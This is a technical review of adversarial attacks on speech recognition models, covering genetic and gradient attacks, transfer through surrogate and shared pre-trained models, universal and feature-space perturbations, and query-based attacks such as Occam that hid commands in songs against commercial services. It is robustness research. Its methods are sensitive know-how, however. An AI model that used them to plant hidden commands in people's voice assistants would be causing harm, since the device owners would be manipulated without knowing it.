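| Pre-training | Transformer with CTC to wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 14.8 to 13.1 | −1.7 | Input, output symbols, possibly size |
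| Labelled speech | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 to 960 hours | 6.9 to 13.1 | +6.2 | Quality of the recordings |

Each score comes from 100 clips, so the margin of error on the difference between two scores is roughly 5 points. Only the difference within the labelled-speech pair is clearly larger than that, and in that pair the model trained on more data suffered more damage.

Four of the changes can be made in sequence, starting from the LSTM encoder-decoder: switch it to CTC, replace its layers with transformer layers, move to the pre-trained base model, and enlarge that model. Over the four steps, the rise in WER falls by about 12 points, far more than chance would produce. The largest drop comes with size and the smallest with pre-training, but no single drop is clearly larger than chance would produce, so we cannot tell from the 2022 results how much each change contributed.

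### Size

The large wav2vec 2.0 model has more than three times as many parameters as the base model, and the genetic attack did about a third less damage to it. Olivier and Raj describe all their models as trained on LibriSpeech, so the two probably learned from the same speech. But this compares only one pair of models on 100 clips, and the difference is at the edge of the margin of error.

Whisper allows a comparison across a longer series of sizes, because its models share a design and most of their training data. White noise did less damage to each larger model. The genetic attack starts from random noise, so it would probably also do less damage as size increases.

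### Layers and decoding

The transformers lost about 3 points less than the LSTMs with either decoder. These two results are not independent, since each encoder appears in both comparisons. In a third comparison, from Pizarro and colleagues' DistriBlock experiments, both English models had a language model attached. The LSTM's error rate rose by 19.6 points and the transformer's by 14.7, but the search had added less noise to the transformer's clips.

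The Kenansville attack avoids that problem, because both models received identical altered clips. At 15 dB, the error rate rose by 15.7 points for the same LSTM and by 10.6 for the transformer. At 10 dB, it rose by 45.1 and 37.6 points respectively. This is better evidence that the transformer was more resistant, but the models may differ in size as well as layer type.

The two models in each decoding pair share an encoder with identical weights, which makes these pairs the best matched in one respect. Attention decoding added 2 to 3 points to the damage. That fits how an attention decoder works, since each wrong fragment becomes part of the context for the next one. The difference may instead come from the search, which used the CTC loss as its fitness for one model and the attention decoder's own loss for the other. The attention decoder's loss may be easier to increase by trial and error.

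### Pre-training

All three wav2vec 2.0 models had smaller rises than the other four models, but the matched pair suggests that self-supervised pre-training was not the decisive change. The transformer with CTC and the wav2vec 2.0 base model both use transformer layers and CTC, and both learned from 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. Their rises were 14.8 and 13.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two wav2vec 2.0 models did much better, but one is larger and the other had far less labelled speech.

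Even the small difference may have nothing to do with pre-training. The wav2vec 2.0 models take in the raw waveform and output single characters from a set of 31 symbols, while the transformer chooses among 5,000 word fragments. Other self-supervised recognisers usually copy the design of wav2vec 2.0, which *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) describes as raw audio passing into convolutional layers and then into a transformer. Comparing recognisers with and without pre-training therefore usually means comparing different input layers too.

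The package of changes does seem to help against deletions. Pizarro and colleagues ran Kenansville on two Mandarin recognisers with the same clips. At 15 dB, the error rate rose by 17.7 points for the wav2vec 2.0 model and 39.2 for the transformer. At 10 dB, the rises were closer, at 58.0 and 69.1 points. The difference of more than 20 points at 15 dB is hard to put down to chance, but we can't tell from it which part of the package helped.

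### Labelled speech

The labelled-speech pair is the most informative in the table. Both models are the base size and started from the same pre-trained encoder, but one was then trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 960. The 100-hour model made nearly twice as many mistakes on unaltered audio, yet fewer in total under the genetic attack (13.2% against 16.6%).

A different attack also left the 960-hour model with a higher error rate than the 100-hour model. Olivier and Raj used gradients to alter clips so that they disturbed the output of the shared pre-trained encoder, then tested both fine-tuned models on them. At 30 dB, the error rate reached 28.6% for the 100-hour model and 48.8% for the 960-hour model. They apparently ran this attack on the full test set, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance than one measured on 100 clips.

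More labelled speech therefore did not protect this model, and it is unclear why it made it more vulnerable. Longer fine-tuning may overwrite some of what the encoder learned in pre-training, but that is a guess. The 100 hours also came from the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, while the full 960 hours include more difficult recordings, but one would expect those to make a recogniser more robust.

### Speech Robust Bench

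*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison, but for disturbances other than the genetic attack. It covers about twenty English recognisers and several Spanish ones, tested on 114 perturbations including background noise, echo, filtering, and changes of speed and pitch. The benchmark also includes recordings of accented speakers, meetings and dinner parties.

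Both adversarial attacks in the benchmark require the target model's weights. One runs PGD on each clip separately, and the other builds a single perturbation on a development set and adds it to every test clip. The benchmark contains no gradient-free attack, so its only evidence on the question is indirect and comes from white noise.

The table gives results for nine of the more accurate English models. The first two columns divide the WER rise by an estimate of how badly each disturbance degraded the sound, so that errors on mild disturbances weigh more. The last two columns give the ordinary WER rise in points. Lower is better in every column. Parakeet and Canary are recognisers from Nvidia, and RNN-T (recurrent neural network transducer) is a decoder suited to live transcription.

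| Recogniser | Ordinary disturbances, average | White noise | PGD on each clip | One perturbation for all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 2.9 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 15.0 | 1.6 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 3.3 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1 billion parameters | 15.9 | 3.2 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary | 17.5 | 2.7 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
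| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 33.5 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 16.2 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 9.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

These models rank differently under random and adversarial perturbations. Wav2vec 2.0 large came last in white noise and first under PGD. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between white noise and PGD is about −0.6, where −1 would mean opposite orders and 1 the same order. The correlation between white noise and the single shared perturbation is close to zero. Nine models are too few for a precise figure, but a recogniser's score in noise is clearly a poor guide to how well it will withstand gradient-based attacks.

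If the genetic attack behaves much like random noise, wav2vec 2.0 large should be the easiest of the nine models to disrupt, and the Parakeet and Whisper large models should be among the hardest. Wav2vec 2.0 large would then have done well in 2022 because Olivier and Raj compared it mainly with smaller models and with LSTMs.

Shah and colleagues also looked for the causes of robustness by fitting lines to the WER rises of all their models. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy, while the amount of training data had little effect. Size also helped within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not within HuBERT. The overall benefit of size agrees with the 2022 comparison of two models of different sizes. However, the single shared perturbation did less damage to Whisper base than to Whisper large.

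They report that CTC models resisted adversarial attacks best and that RNN-T models did best against ordinary disturbances, but the finding on CTC is weaker than it looks. The CTC models with low scores under PGD, where lower is better, are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which also had self-supervised pre-training. The two large Parakeet models provide a fairer test because they come from one family and have the same number of parameters. Under PGD, the CTC version did slightly worse than the RNN-T version, at 71.2 against 69.1. The apparent advantage of CTC may therefore come from pre-training, or from something else in the wav2vec 2.0 design.

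In self-training, a recogniser transcribes unlabelled speech and then learns from its own transcripts. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model coped better with ordinary disturbances than the plain large model (33.5 against 42.4) but lost 10 points more under PGD. Like the 100-hour and 960-hour pair, this suggests that more transcripts can improve a recogniser and still leave it more exposed to some attacks. The single shared perturbation, however, did less than half as much damage to the self-trained model as to the plain one.

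### Training on noisy speech

The kind of data may matter more than the quantity. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* comes closest to a controlled experiment, because it varies the training audio while keeping the design fixed. The researchers trained each of four SpeechBrain recognisers in three ways on 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech: with the audio unchanged, with playback up to 5% slower or faster, and with speed changes, background noise and echo together. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to produce 300 targeted examples for each of the twelve models.

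In the table, the figure before each slash is for training on unaltered audio, and the figure after it is for training on audio with noise, echo and speed changes. A lower segmental SNR means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

| Recogniser | WER rise in noise (points) | Exact target (%) | Segmental SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 2.28 / 2.17 | 100 / 100 | 18.5 / 18.3 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 5,000 word fragments | 11.35 / 2.95 | 88.3 / 74.0 | 9.3 / 6.7 |
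| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 1,000 word fragments | 11.85 / 4.34 | 98.3 / 96.0 | 19.4 / 15.9 |
| Transformer | 10.01 / 10.34 | 100 / 100 | 28.9 / 27.6 |

Noise training made the recurrent models far more tolerant of noise and somewhat harder to attack, but it hardly changed the wav2vec 2.0 model or the transformer in either respect. The wav2vec 2.0 model had little to gain, perhaps because its pre-training data already included noisy speech. The researchers link the weak effect on both models to the models' greater reliance on pre-trained parts, especially for extracting features from the audio. The transformer's WER in noise fell slightly, from 19.91% to 18.85%, but its WER on clean speech fell slightly more, so the gap between the two did not shrink.

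The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack does not hold across architectures. Without noise training, the transformer and the recurrent models lost similar amounts of accuracy in noise, but the attack on the transformer succeeded with a perturbation 10 to 20 dB quieter. Training with speed changes alone made wav2vec 2.0 harder to attack, lowering the segmental SNR from 18.5 to 14.1 dB, but oddly the benefit vanished when the researchers added noise and echo as well. Only one model was reported for each kind of training, so this could be variation between training runs.

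The tables cover only a gradient attack. The project page for *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* has only a few examples of gradient-free attacks, all from a recurrent model. On two sentences altered by the genetic attack, totalling 19 words, the model made 11 errors when trained without augmentation, 10 when trained with speed changes and 6 when trained with noise. The segmental SNR was practically the same for all three. Some of the errors are only spelling differences, such as "showed" for the archaic "shewd".

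The two Kenansville examples are harder to compare because the amount deleted varies between versions. In one, the noise-trained model made one error in ten words at 9 dB, while the model trained without changes made two errors at 19 dB. The researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show the average size of the benefit, but they are consistent with noise tolerance weakening blind search.

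### Evidence against the noise-tolerance account

Among the English models that Pizarro and colleagues tested, the LSTM coped better with noise than the transformer, but the genetic attack and Kenansville both did more damage to the LSTM. In background noise and echo, the LSTM had a WER of 8.46% and the transformer 11.87%. Compared with clean speech, the noise added about 30 errors in 969 words for the LSTM and about 85 for the transformer. This does not fit the idea that noise tolerance is what weakens blind search, because the LSTM should then have resisted the genetic attack better.

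The type of noise may explain the mismatch. Background recordings and echo differ from the hiss that a genetic attack adds, and a recogniser can tolerate one but not the other. Canary, for example, was second best of the nine models in white noise, but echo and room acoustics hurt it over three times as much as they hurt Whisper large. The transformer's clips also contained less genetic noise than the LSTM's, which would have made the attack look weaker on the transformer. With only 100 clips, a few badly garbled transcripts could produce most of the 85 errors.

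These points show only that background noise was not a proper test of the account, not that the account is right. The evidence so far is divided. Noise training helped in the two published examples of the genetic attack, but two models trained by one team ranked in the opposite order from what the account predicts.

Noise tolerance may help some attackers. *ALIF* (2024) describes a black-box attack that starts from the attacker's phrase and distorts it until people no longer recognise it. This works only if the recogniser still transcribes the phrase correctly, so a recogniser that copes well with distortion is a better target. The researchers mixed 200 LibriSpeech sentences with white noise and other sounds and played them to five commercial recognisers. Amazon's was fairly robust and Google's was the least robust. They compared these results with their attack's success and suggest that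 more robust recognisers may be more vulnerable, but five services are too few to establish a trend.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The existing paired comparisons give reasonably good evidence that neither more labelled speech nor attention decoding reduced the damage. Model size is the best-supported explanation for the improvement, though most of the evidence for it comes from noise and gradient attacks. Transformer layers probably help a little. The effect of pre-training cannot yet be separated from the effects of the input and the output symbols.

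The missing model for pre-training is a wav2vec 2.0 network that starts from random weights and learns only from the 960 transcribed hours. Comparing it with the usual pre-trained version would keep the input, layers, size and output symbols the same. A full experiment would extend this to a grid, with two settings for each of four factors:

- about 95 or 317 million parameters
- LSTM or transformer layers
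- with or without pre-training
- 100 or 960 hours of labelled speech, drawn from recordings of the same quality

That makes 16 combinations, all of which would need the same waveform input, the same output characters and CTC decoding without a language model. Training each combination three times, from different random starting points, would take 48 training runs and show how much models from the same combination differ. A second set with noisy training audio would test noise tolerance directly.

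The researchers should then run the genetic attack on every model, using the same clips and number of queries and scaling the perturbation to 20 dB on each clip. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of clips, so cutting it from 5 points to 2 would take about 625 clips. The researchers should also test each model with unselected random noise at the same level. Subtracting the damage done by this noise from the damage done by the genetic attack would show how much the search contributes, and whether newer models resist the search or only the noise it starts from.

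An easier first step, which requires no training, is to run the genetic attack and white noise on existing models. Whisper's published models cover a fortyfold range of sizes, and Parakeet comes in two sizes, each with either a CTC or an RNN-T decoder. Running both on these nine models would test the effects of size and decoding on recognisers that people use. It would also show whether the models rank in the same order under the attack as they do in noise.

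## Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker who cannot see a recogniser's weights can use the gradients of a substitute model. This attack is black-box, because it uses nothing from inside the target, but it is not gradient-free. The attacker may not need to query the target while preparing the audio. A recogniser can therefore withstand the genetic attack, which needs access to its scores, and still be fooled by an attacker with less access.

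### The angle between two gradients

A small perturbation made on the surrogate raises the target's loss roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of transfer on the same approximation. If the two models reacted to audio in unrelated ways, the angle would be close to 90 degrees and the perturbation would do no more harm than random noise.

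A substitute's gradient can be useful even if it only loosely matches the target's. If the cosine between them is 0.1, the perturbation has a tenth of the effect of a white-box one of the same size, so the attacker must make it 20 dB louder to compensate. But for a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, it is still about 28 times as effective as random noise of the same size. An attacker with score access would need about 800 well-used measurements of the target's loss to learn an equally good direction from the target alone.

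A targeted attack is harder to transfer than an untargeted one, because the second model has to output every character of the chosen text. If each of 20 characters transferred with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the whole text would transfer only 12% of the time. An untargeted attack can still succeed when some of the errors it causes don't transfer.

### Chosen sentences rarely transferred

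For years, targeted attacks on speech recognisers seemed to work only on the model they were made for. Olivier and Raj cite the 2020 survey in which Abdullah and colleagues reported that targeted perturbations failed to transfer even between DeepSpeech2 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested transfer between DeepSpeech2 and a newer transformer with attention decoding. They trained both on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech and attacked 100 clips. The first two attacks in the table change each sample by at most 0.001. One takes a single gradient step and the other is PGD with seven steps. The third is a longer targeted attack that hides its noise under the louder parts of the speech. The table gives WERs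 in percent.

| Attack | DeepSpeech2: own / transferred | Transformer: own / transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Single gradient step | 34.6 / 15.1 | 10.2 / 5.4 |
| PGD | 46.4 / 13.7 | 7.9 / 8.0 |
| Targeted, against the true transcript | 102.4 / 81.2 | 102.6 / 17.9 |
| Targeted, against the chosen text | 5.1 / 99.5 | 4.0 / 102.3 |

The last row shows that the targeted attack nearly always worked on the model it was made on and never usefully on the other. Targeted perturbations made on the transformer still ruined DeepSpeech2's transcripts, but Żelasko and colleagues point out that these perturbations were loud. The untargeted attacks lost most of their effect on DeepSpeech2. The remaining effect was probably not due to noise alone, since random noise of a similar size had little effect on either model.

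*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) varied each stage of a recogniser in turn to find what limits transfer. It identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: the type of input, the use of MFCCs, recurrent layers, the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the sequence. Intuitively, a longer text has more symbols to get right, and a larger vocabulary offers more wrong alternatives for each.

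Newer recognisers lack some of these obstacles. Wav2vec 2.0 uses neither MFCCs nor recurrent layers, and the versions that Olivier and Raj attacked choose among only 31 symbols. If this explanation is right, the change of design could have made transfer easier even without self-supervised pre-training.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that whether an attack transfers between models may depend more on the robustness of the perturbation than on the similarity of the models. A perturbation fitted too closely to DeepSpeech can depend on details that no other model shares. The survey's example is CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. Its designers made the perturbation withstand random noise, and the attack then transferred from an open-source recogniser to a commercial one.

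### Self-supervised models reverse the pattern

In 2022, Olivier and Raj tested two attacks on seven pairs of surrogate and target models: untargeted PGD at 25 dB and the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. Success means a high WER in the PGD column but a low WER in the last column.

| Surrogate | Target | Target's clean WER (%) | WER under PGD (%) | WER against the chosen sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
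| LSTM, CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0 | 121 | 85.8 |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0 | 14.1 | 95.8 |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1 | 34.3 | 108 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3 | 80.0 | 48.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5 | 84.4 | 61.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9 | 45.9 | 91.4 |
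| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5 | 37.5 | 62.7 |

The two base models started from the same pre-trained encoder, and PGD perturbations made on either one ruined most of the other's transcript. Targeted perturbations also partly transferred, which Olivier and Raj believed nobody had achieved before on speech recognisers. The two LSTM models also share an encoder, but only the untargeted attack transferred between them.

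The genetic attack raised the large wav2vec 2.0 model's WER by only 8 points at 20 dB. A perturbation made on the base model raised it by 43 points, although this perturbation was little more than half the size of the genetic attack's. The attacker had neither the large model's weights nor its outputs, and the large model has its own encoder. Its low WER under the genetic attack therefore did not mean that an outsider could do little damage.

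Olivier and Raj then removed the labelled part of the surrogate. Companies often take a public pre-trained encoder and fine-tune it privately, so an attacker may have the encoder but not the finished recogniser. If c(x) is the encoder's output for the audio x, the attacker looks for a small δ that maximises

$$\|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|_2^2$$

This attack requires no transcript, because it only pushes the encoder's output away from its normal value. The table gives each model's WER when the perturbation was made using only the public base encoder, and repeats the genetic attack's results for comparison. All figures are percentages.

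| Target | Clean | Encoder attack, 30 dB | Encoder attack, 20 dB | Genetic attack, about 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5 | 48.8 | 96.4 | 16.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3 | 28.6 | 82.3 | 13.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0 | 6.9 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 21.6 |
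| Transformer, CTC | 5.9 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 20.6 |

The encoder attack broke the two models that contain the encoder and did little to the rest at 30 dB. A private recogniser built on a public encoder is therefore vulnerable to this attack, and using a different encoder avoids it. The large model was vulnerable to perturbations made against a finished base recogniser, but hardly to those made against the base encoder alone. Disturbing the transcript seems to exploit something the two models share, while disturbing the encoder's output exploits details of one network.

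For the large model and both LSTM models, the encoder attack at 20 dB did almost as much damage as the genetic attack. The encoder attack used nothing from these models, while the genetic attack queried them for 2,000 generations. The genetic attack therefore gained very little from its queries on these three models. On the transformers, it did clearly better than the encoder attack.

### Does pre-training itself cause transfer?

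Olivier and Raj had tested only one self-supervised design. The follow-up, *Watch What You Pretrain For*, extended the targeted attack to HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM, three other models that first learn from unlabelled speech. With perturbations at 30 dB, the attack did best on the largest HuBERT model, with a success rate of 80.9%. This rate is one minus the WER against the chosen sentence, so it is roughly the share of the attacker's words that came out right, not the share of clips that were perfect.

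Success varied widely. The rate was only 21.7% on WavLM, and between 6% and 7.5% on recognisers without self-supervised pre-training. Rates this low may be close to zero in practice, because two unrelated English sentences can share a few common words.

The follow-up includes an ablation, which changes one ingredient at a time, to separate the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture. The 2022 preprint concluded that pre-training was the main cause of transfer. The 2023 workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj), calls it "a major cause", which is the safer claim. The proposed explanation is that self-supervised models extract overlapping features from speech, so a perturbation that imitates the features of the chosen sentence on one model also imitates them on another.

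### Private models built on public ones

Models without self-supervised pre-training can also share weights. Whisper was trained on transcribed speech, and developers often fine-tune it for one language and keep the result private. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues measured how much protection this secrecy gives. They fine-tuned four public models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic recordings from Common Voice. They then used the original public versions to create untargeted perturbations, without querying the fine-tuned models, and tested the perturbed audio on the fine-tuned versions. The SNR was at least 27 dB.

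The table gives average percentages over the three languages. The large wav2vec 2.0 model here is a multilingual version, and MMS is another multilingual recogniser, with a billion parameters.

| Public model | Fine-tuned: clean / attacked WER | With defence: clean / attacked WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6 / 93.4 | 17.8 / 27.5 |
| Whisper large v3 turbo | 15.7 / 83.4 | 16.9 / 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 18.3 / 100.4 | 22.4 / 31.4 |
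| MMS | 15.9 / 93.1 | 18.5 / 26.4 |

Overall, the attack raised the word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The Whisper models did about as badly as the others, so sharing a base model is enough for untargeted attacks to transfer, whether or not that base model had self-supervised pre-training. According to Nafez and colleagues, the weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

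Their defence, TransferBreaker, adds attacked recordings to the fine-tuning data. It generates some using the fixed public model, which an outsider would attack, and others using a mixture of the public and private models' gradients. It also adds a penalty when the private model's internal encoding of an attacked clip moves away from the public model's encoding of the clean clip. This cut the average attacked WER to 27.8%, while the clean WER rose to 18.9%. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which attacks the private model as it learns, left the attacked WER at 42.8%.

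An attacker who knows about the defence can overcome part of its protection by applying the same procedure to other data and using the resulting model as the surrogate. In six tests on Polish and Portuguese, this raised the defended models' WER to between 37% and 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks from the public model. The defended models still did much better than undefended ones, but some of their apparent robustness came from the attacker using the wrong surrogate.

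### One sound for every recording

A universal perturbation is a single sound that works on many recordings. The attacker computes it once and can then use it to disrupt future speech. An attack can work across recordings without transferring between models, and vice versa.

Muting Whisper, the 2024 silencing attack by Raina and colleagues, raised the WER of Whisper small to 99.5%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that adversarial training cut this to about 6%, close to the clean error rate. Attacks in this group also transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models with CTC. This is not surprising, because a sound that ends Whisper's transcript early does so by triggering its end symbol, and CTC has no such symbol.

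If the disruptive sound never changed, a designer who knew it could make the listener's software subtract it. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) avoided this by training a network to produce a new sound every half second. The network takes in the last two seconds of speech and predicts a sound that will disrupt whatever the person says next. They trained it with gradients from DeepSpeech and capped the sound at 0.8% of the speech's peak, a level they compare to a quiet air conditioner.

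The sound raised DeepSpeech's WER from 11.3% to 80.2%. On wav2vec 2.0, which was not used in the training, WER rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. Uniform random noise with the same cap left wav2vec 2.0 at 3.9%, and even noise with a cap six times higher raised it only to 22.0%. This control, which many transfer studies lack, shows that the damage came from the perturbation's shape and not just its loudness. Only 6.4% of characters were wrong on wav2vec 2.0, though, compared with 51.4% on DeepSpeech, so many of its wrong words probably differed from the right ones by only a letter or two.

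### Several surrogates at once

If a perturbation fails to transfer because it fits one surrogate too closely, the attacker can require it to work on several. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ZQ-Attack, which does this for chosen commands. It updates the perturbation on each surrogate in turn, taking account of the earlier ones, and its surrogates include convolutional and transformer designs.

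ZQ-Attack also starts from audio that all recognisers can transcribe. It takes a synthetic recording of the command, turns it down as far as the surrogates allow, and then refines it with gradient steps. Earlier attacks usually started from silence or random noise.

Fang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded every time on 16 open-source recognisers, at an average SNR of 19.7 dB, and on four online services, at 21.9 dB. It also succeeded every time when played through the air to two commercial voice-controlled devices, at 15.8 dB. They give success rates of roughly 30% to 50% for earlier zero-query attacks.

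These results refute any general claim that targeted attacks on speech cannot transfer, but their perturbations are louder, at about 20 dB compared with 30 dB in the self-supervised experiments, and may be audible. The added sound also begins as a spoken command, so the recogniser is partly transcribing something that is really there. This makes the transfer easier to explain and a listening test especially important.

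### Changing features instead of samples

Another way to avoid overfitting is to alter a representation of the speech that many recognisers share. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, moved towards this by using speech-representation models to guide the perturbation. In June 2026, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* went further by adding no noise to the waveform.

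The attack passes the clean audio x through WavLM, the encoder E, which turns it into a sequence of features. It adds a perturbation δ to these features and rebuilds audio from them with a vocoder V, a network that converts speech features into a waveform:

$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta)$$

The size of δ can be at most 10% of the size of the original features. Whisper small, the surrogate, then transcribes the rebuilt audio. The attacker backpropagates the loss on the true transcript through Whisper and the vocoder to get its gradient with respect to δ, and repeats the cycle 50 times. Two penalties discourage abrupt changes in the features and unnatural high frequencies. A clip takes about ten seconds to prepare.

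On 999 LibriSpeech clips, the attack gave Whisper small a WER of 75.4%. The same audio gave 53.0% on Whisper large, 39.8% on a HuBERT model with CTC and 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC. On average, the attack beat the strongest competing attack by 26.6 points. The competing attacks added noise to the waveform or a sound before the speech, and most left the CTC models near their normal error rates.

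The feature attack also worked on models trained to resist waveform noise. Adversarial training cut the WER of Whisper small under PGD from 61% to 8–10%, but its WER under the feature attack stayed at 67–71%. Testing with PGD alone would have made the trained models look almost immune, although the strongest waveform attack in the study still gave them WERs of 30–39%.

In one test, 100 sentences from three speakers were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones. The WER was 7.5% for clean speech and 78.2% for attacked speech. The paper does not name the recogniser used, so the result shows that the attack still works after playback, but not that it also transfers to another recogniser under these conditions.

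### Whether people still hear the words

Signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure for rebuilt audio, because a vocoder can shift the waveform slightly without any audible change, and the difference between the original and rebuilt signals may still be large. The attack could also appear to succeed by changing the speech so much that the original words are no longer there, in which case the recogniser would be right to transcribe something else.

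*Beyond Waveform Robustness* therefore relies on ten volunteers. They could not tell the clean and attacked versions apart in 86% of pairs, and when they heard only attacked clips, they noticed no significant distortion in 92%. The words also seem to have remained almost fully intelligible, since the volunteers' transcripts of the attacked audio had a WER of 5.47%. The study gives no figure for the same people on clean audio, but the paid transcribers in the DeepSpeech2 study had a WER of 5.83% on clean LibriSpeech.

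Rebuilding the speech did not cause the recogniser's errors either. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks Whisper and kept the rest, the WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% on the original recordings. Automatic ratings of speech quality fell only slightly, for example from 3.76 to 3.59 on one scale from 1 to 5.

The listening test is small, and its result could be too favourable. The volunteers heard some clips in both clean and altered versions, and the study does not report whether they transcribed those clips or ones they had heard only in altered form. Someone who has just heard the clean sentence will find the altered one easier to understand. A stricter test would give each listener only one version of each sentence and compare the error rates for clean and altered versions.

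## Stronger gradient-free search: better optimisers and changes to speech itself

Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison included no gradient-free method stronger than the genetic attack (2018) and Kenansville (2019), although stronger ones existed by then. In 2021, a team made commercial services output commands of its choosing, using only the transcripts that the services returned. Later attacks searched over features of speech, such as its rhythm or the way each sound is pronounced, instead of adjusting individual audio samples. These attacks are the best evidence that an attacker without gradients can still do damage, but their success rates need careful reading.

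### Starting from the attacker's phrase

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, attacked speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. Their attack, Occam, works backwards compared with the genetic attack. It starts from a synthetic recording of the target phrase, which the service already transcribes as the attacker wants. It then moves this recording towards the original one for as long as the transcript stays the same. If x is the original audio, x′ the altered audio, t the target text and D the distance between two recordings, Occam solves

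$$\min_{x'} \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } f(x') = t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker can compute the distance at home, so the service only has to reveal whether the text is still t.

Occam first uses a binary search of 15 queries to find a recording close to the point where the recogniser would stop outputting the target text. It then runs an optimiser called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which adds random noise to the current recording, moves it slightly towards the original, and keeps the result only if it is closer to the original and still produces the target text. After each success, the optimiser widens the noise distribution along the direction that worked, so later steps are more likely to go the same way.

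CMA-ES performs poorly with tens of thousands of variables, so Occam splits the samples into groups and improves one group at a time. It doubles or halves the number of groups, whichever makes faster progress.

Zheng and colleagues chose ten commands, such as "open the door" and "turn off the light", and used ten songs as the original audio. They allowed 30,000 queries per clip, or 10,000 for Google. They also ran an existing attack that uses CMA-ES without the grouping. The table gives the average SNR in decibels.

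| Service | Targeted: CMA-ES alone | Targeted: Occam | Untargeted: CMA-ES alone | Untargeted: Occam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.1 | 15.3 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Microsoft | 6.6 | 10.7 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| Alibaba | 7.2 | 17.8 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Tencent | 9.1 | 16.7 | 30.2 | 31.7 |
| iFlytek | 6.5 | 11.2 | 38.6 | 40.5 |
| Average | 7.1 | 14.4 | 31.0 | 32.4 |

Both attacks succeeded on every clip. For the targeted attacks this was guaranteed, because the search starts from a success and never accepts a failure, so the useful result is how quiet the perturbation became. The better optimiser, which groups the samples, made the targeted perturbation 7 dB quieter on average for the same number of queries, cutting its size by more than half.

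Grouping made little difference to the untargeted attack, which took only 200 queries and ended at about 30 dB either way. This looks far stronger than the genetic attack, but any changed transcript counted as a success, and Zheng and colleagues report no WER. The audio was apparently the same set of songs. A recogniser's transcript of sung lyrics is probably already unstable, so a faint disturbance may be enough to change a word.

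### How loud, how fragile and how old

An average of 14.4 dB is well outside the 20 dB limit that Olivier and Raj used. Zheng and colleagues played clips made by Occam to 30 volunteers at different SNRs. At 14 dB, listeners heard talking 37% of the time and recognised more than half of the command 7% of the time after one hearing. At 8 dB, the figures were 85% and 31%. The SNR also varied widely with the command, from 9 dB for "turn off the window" to 38 dB for "what time is it" across 60 commands on Alibaba's service.

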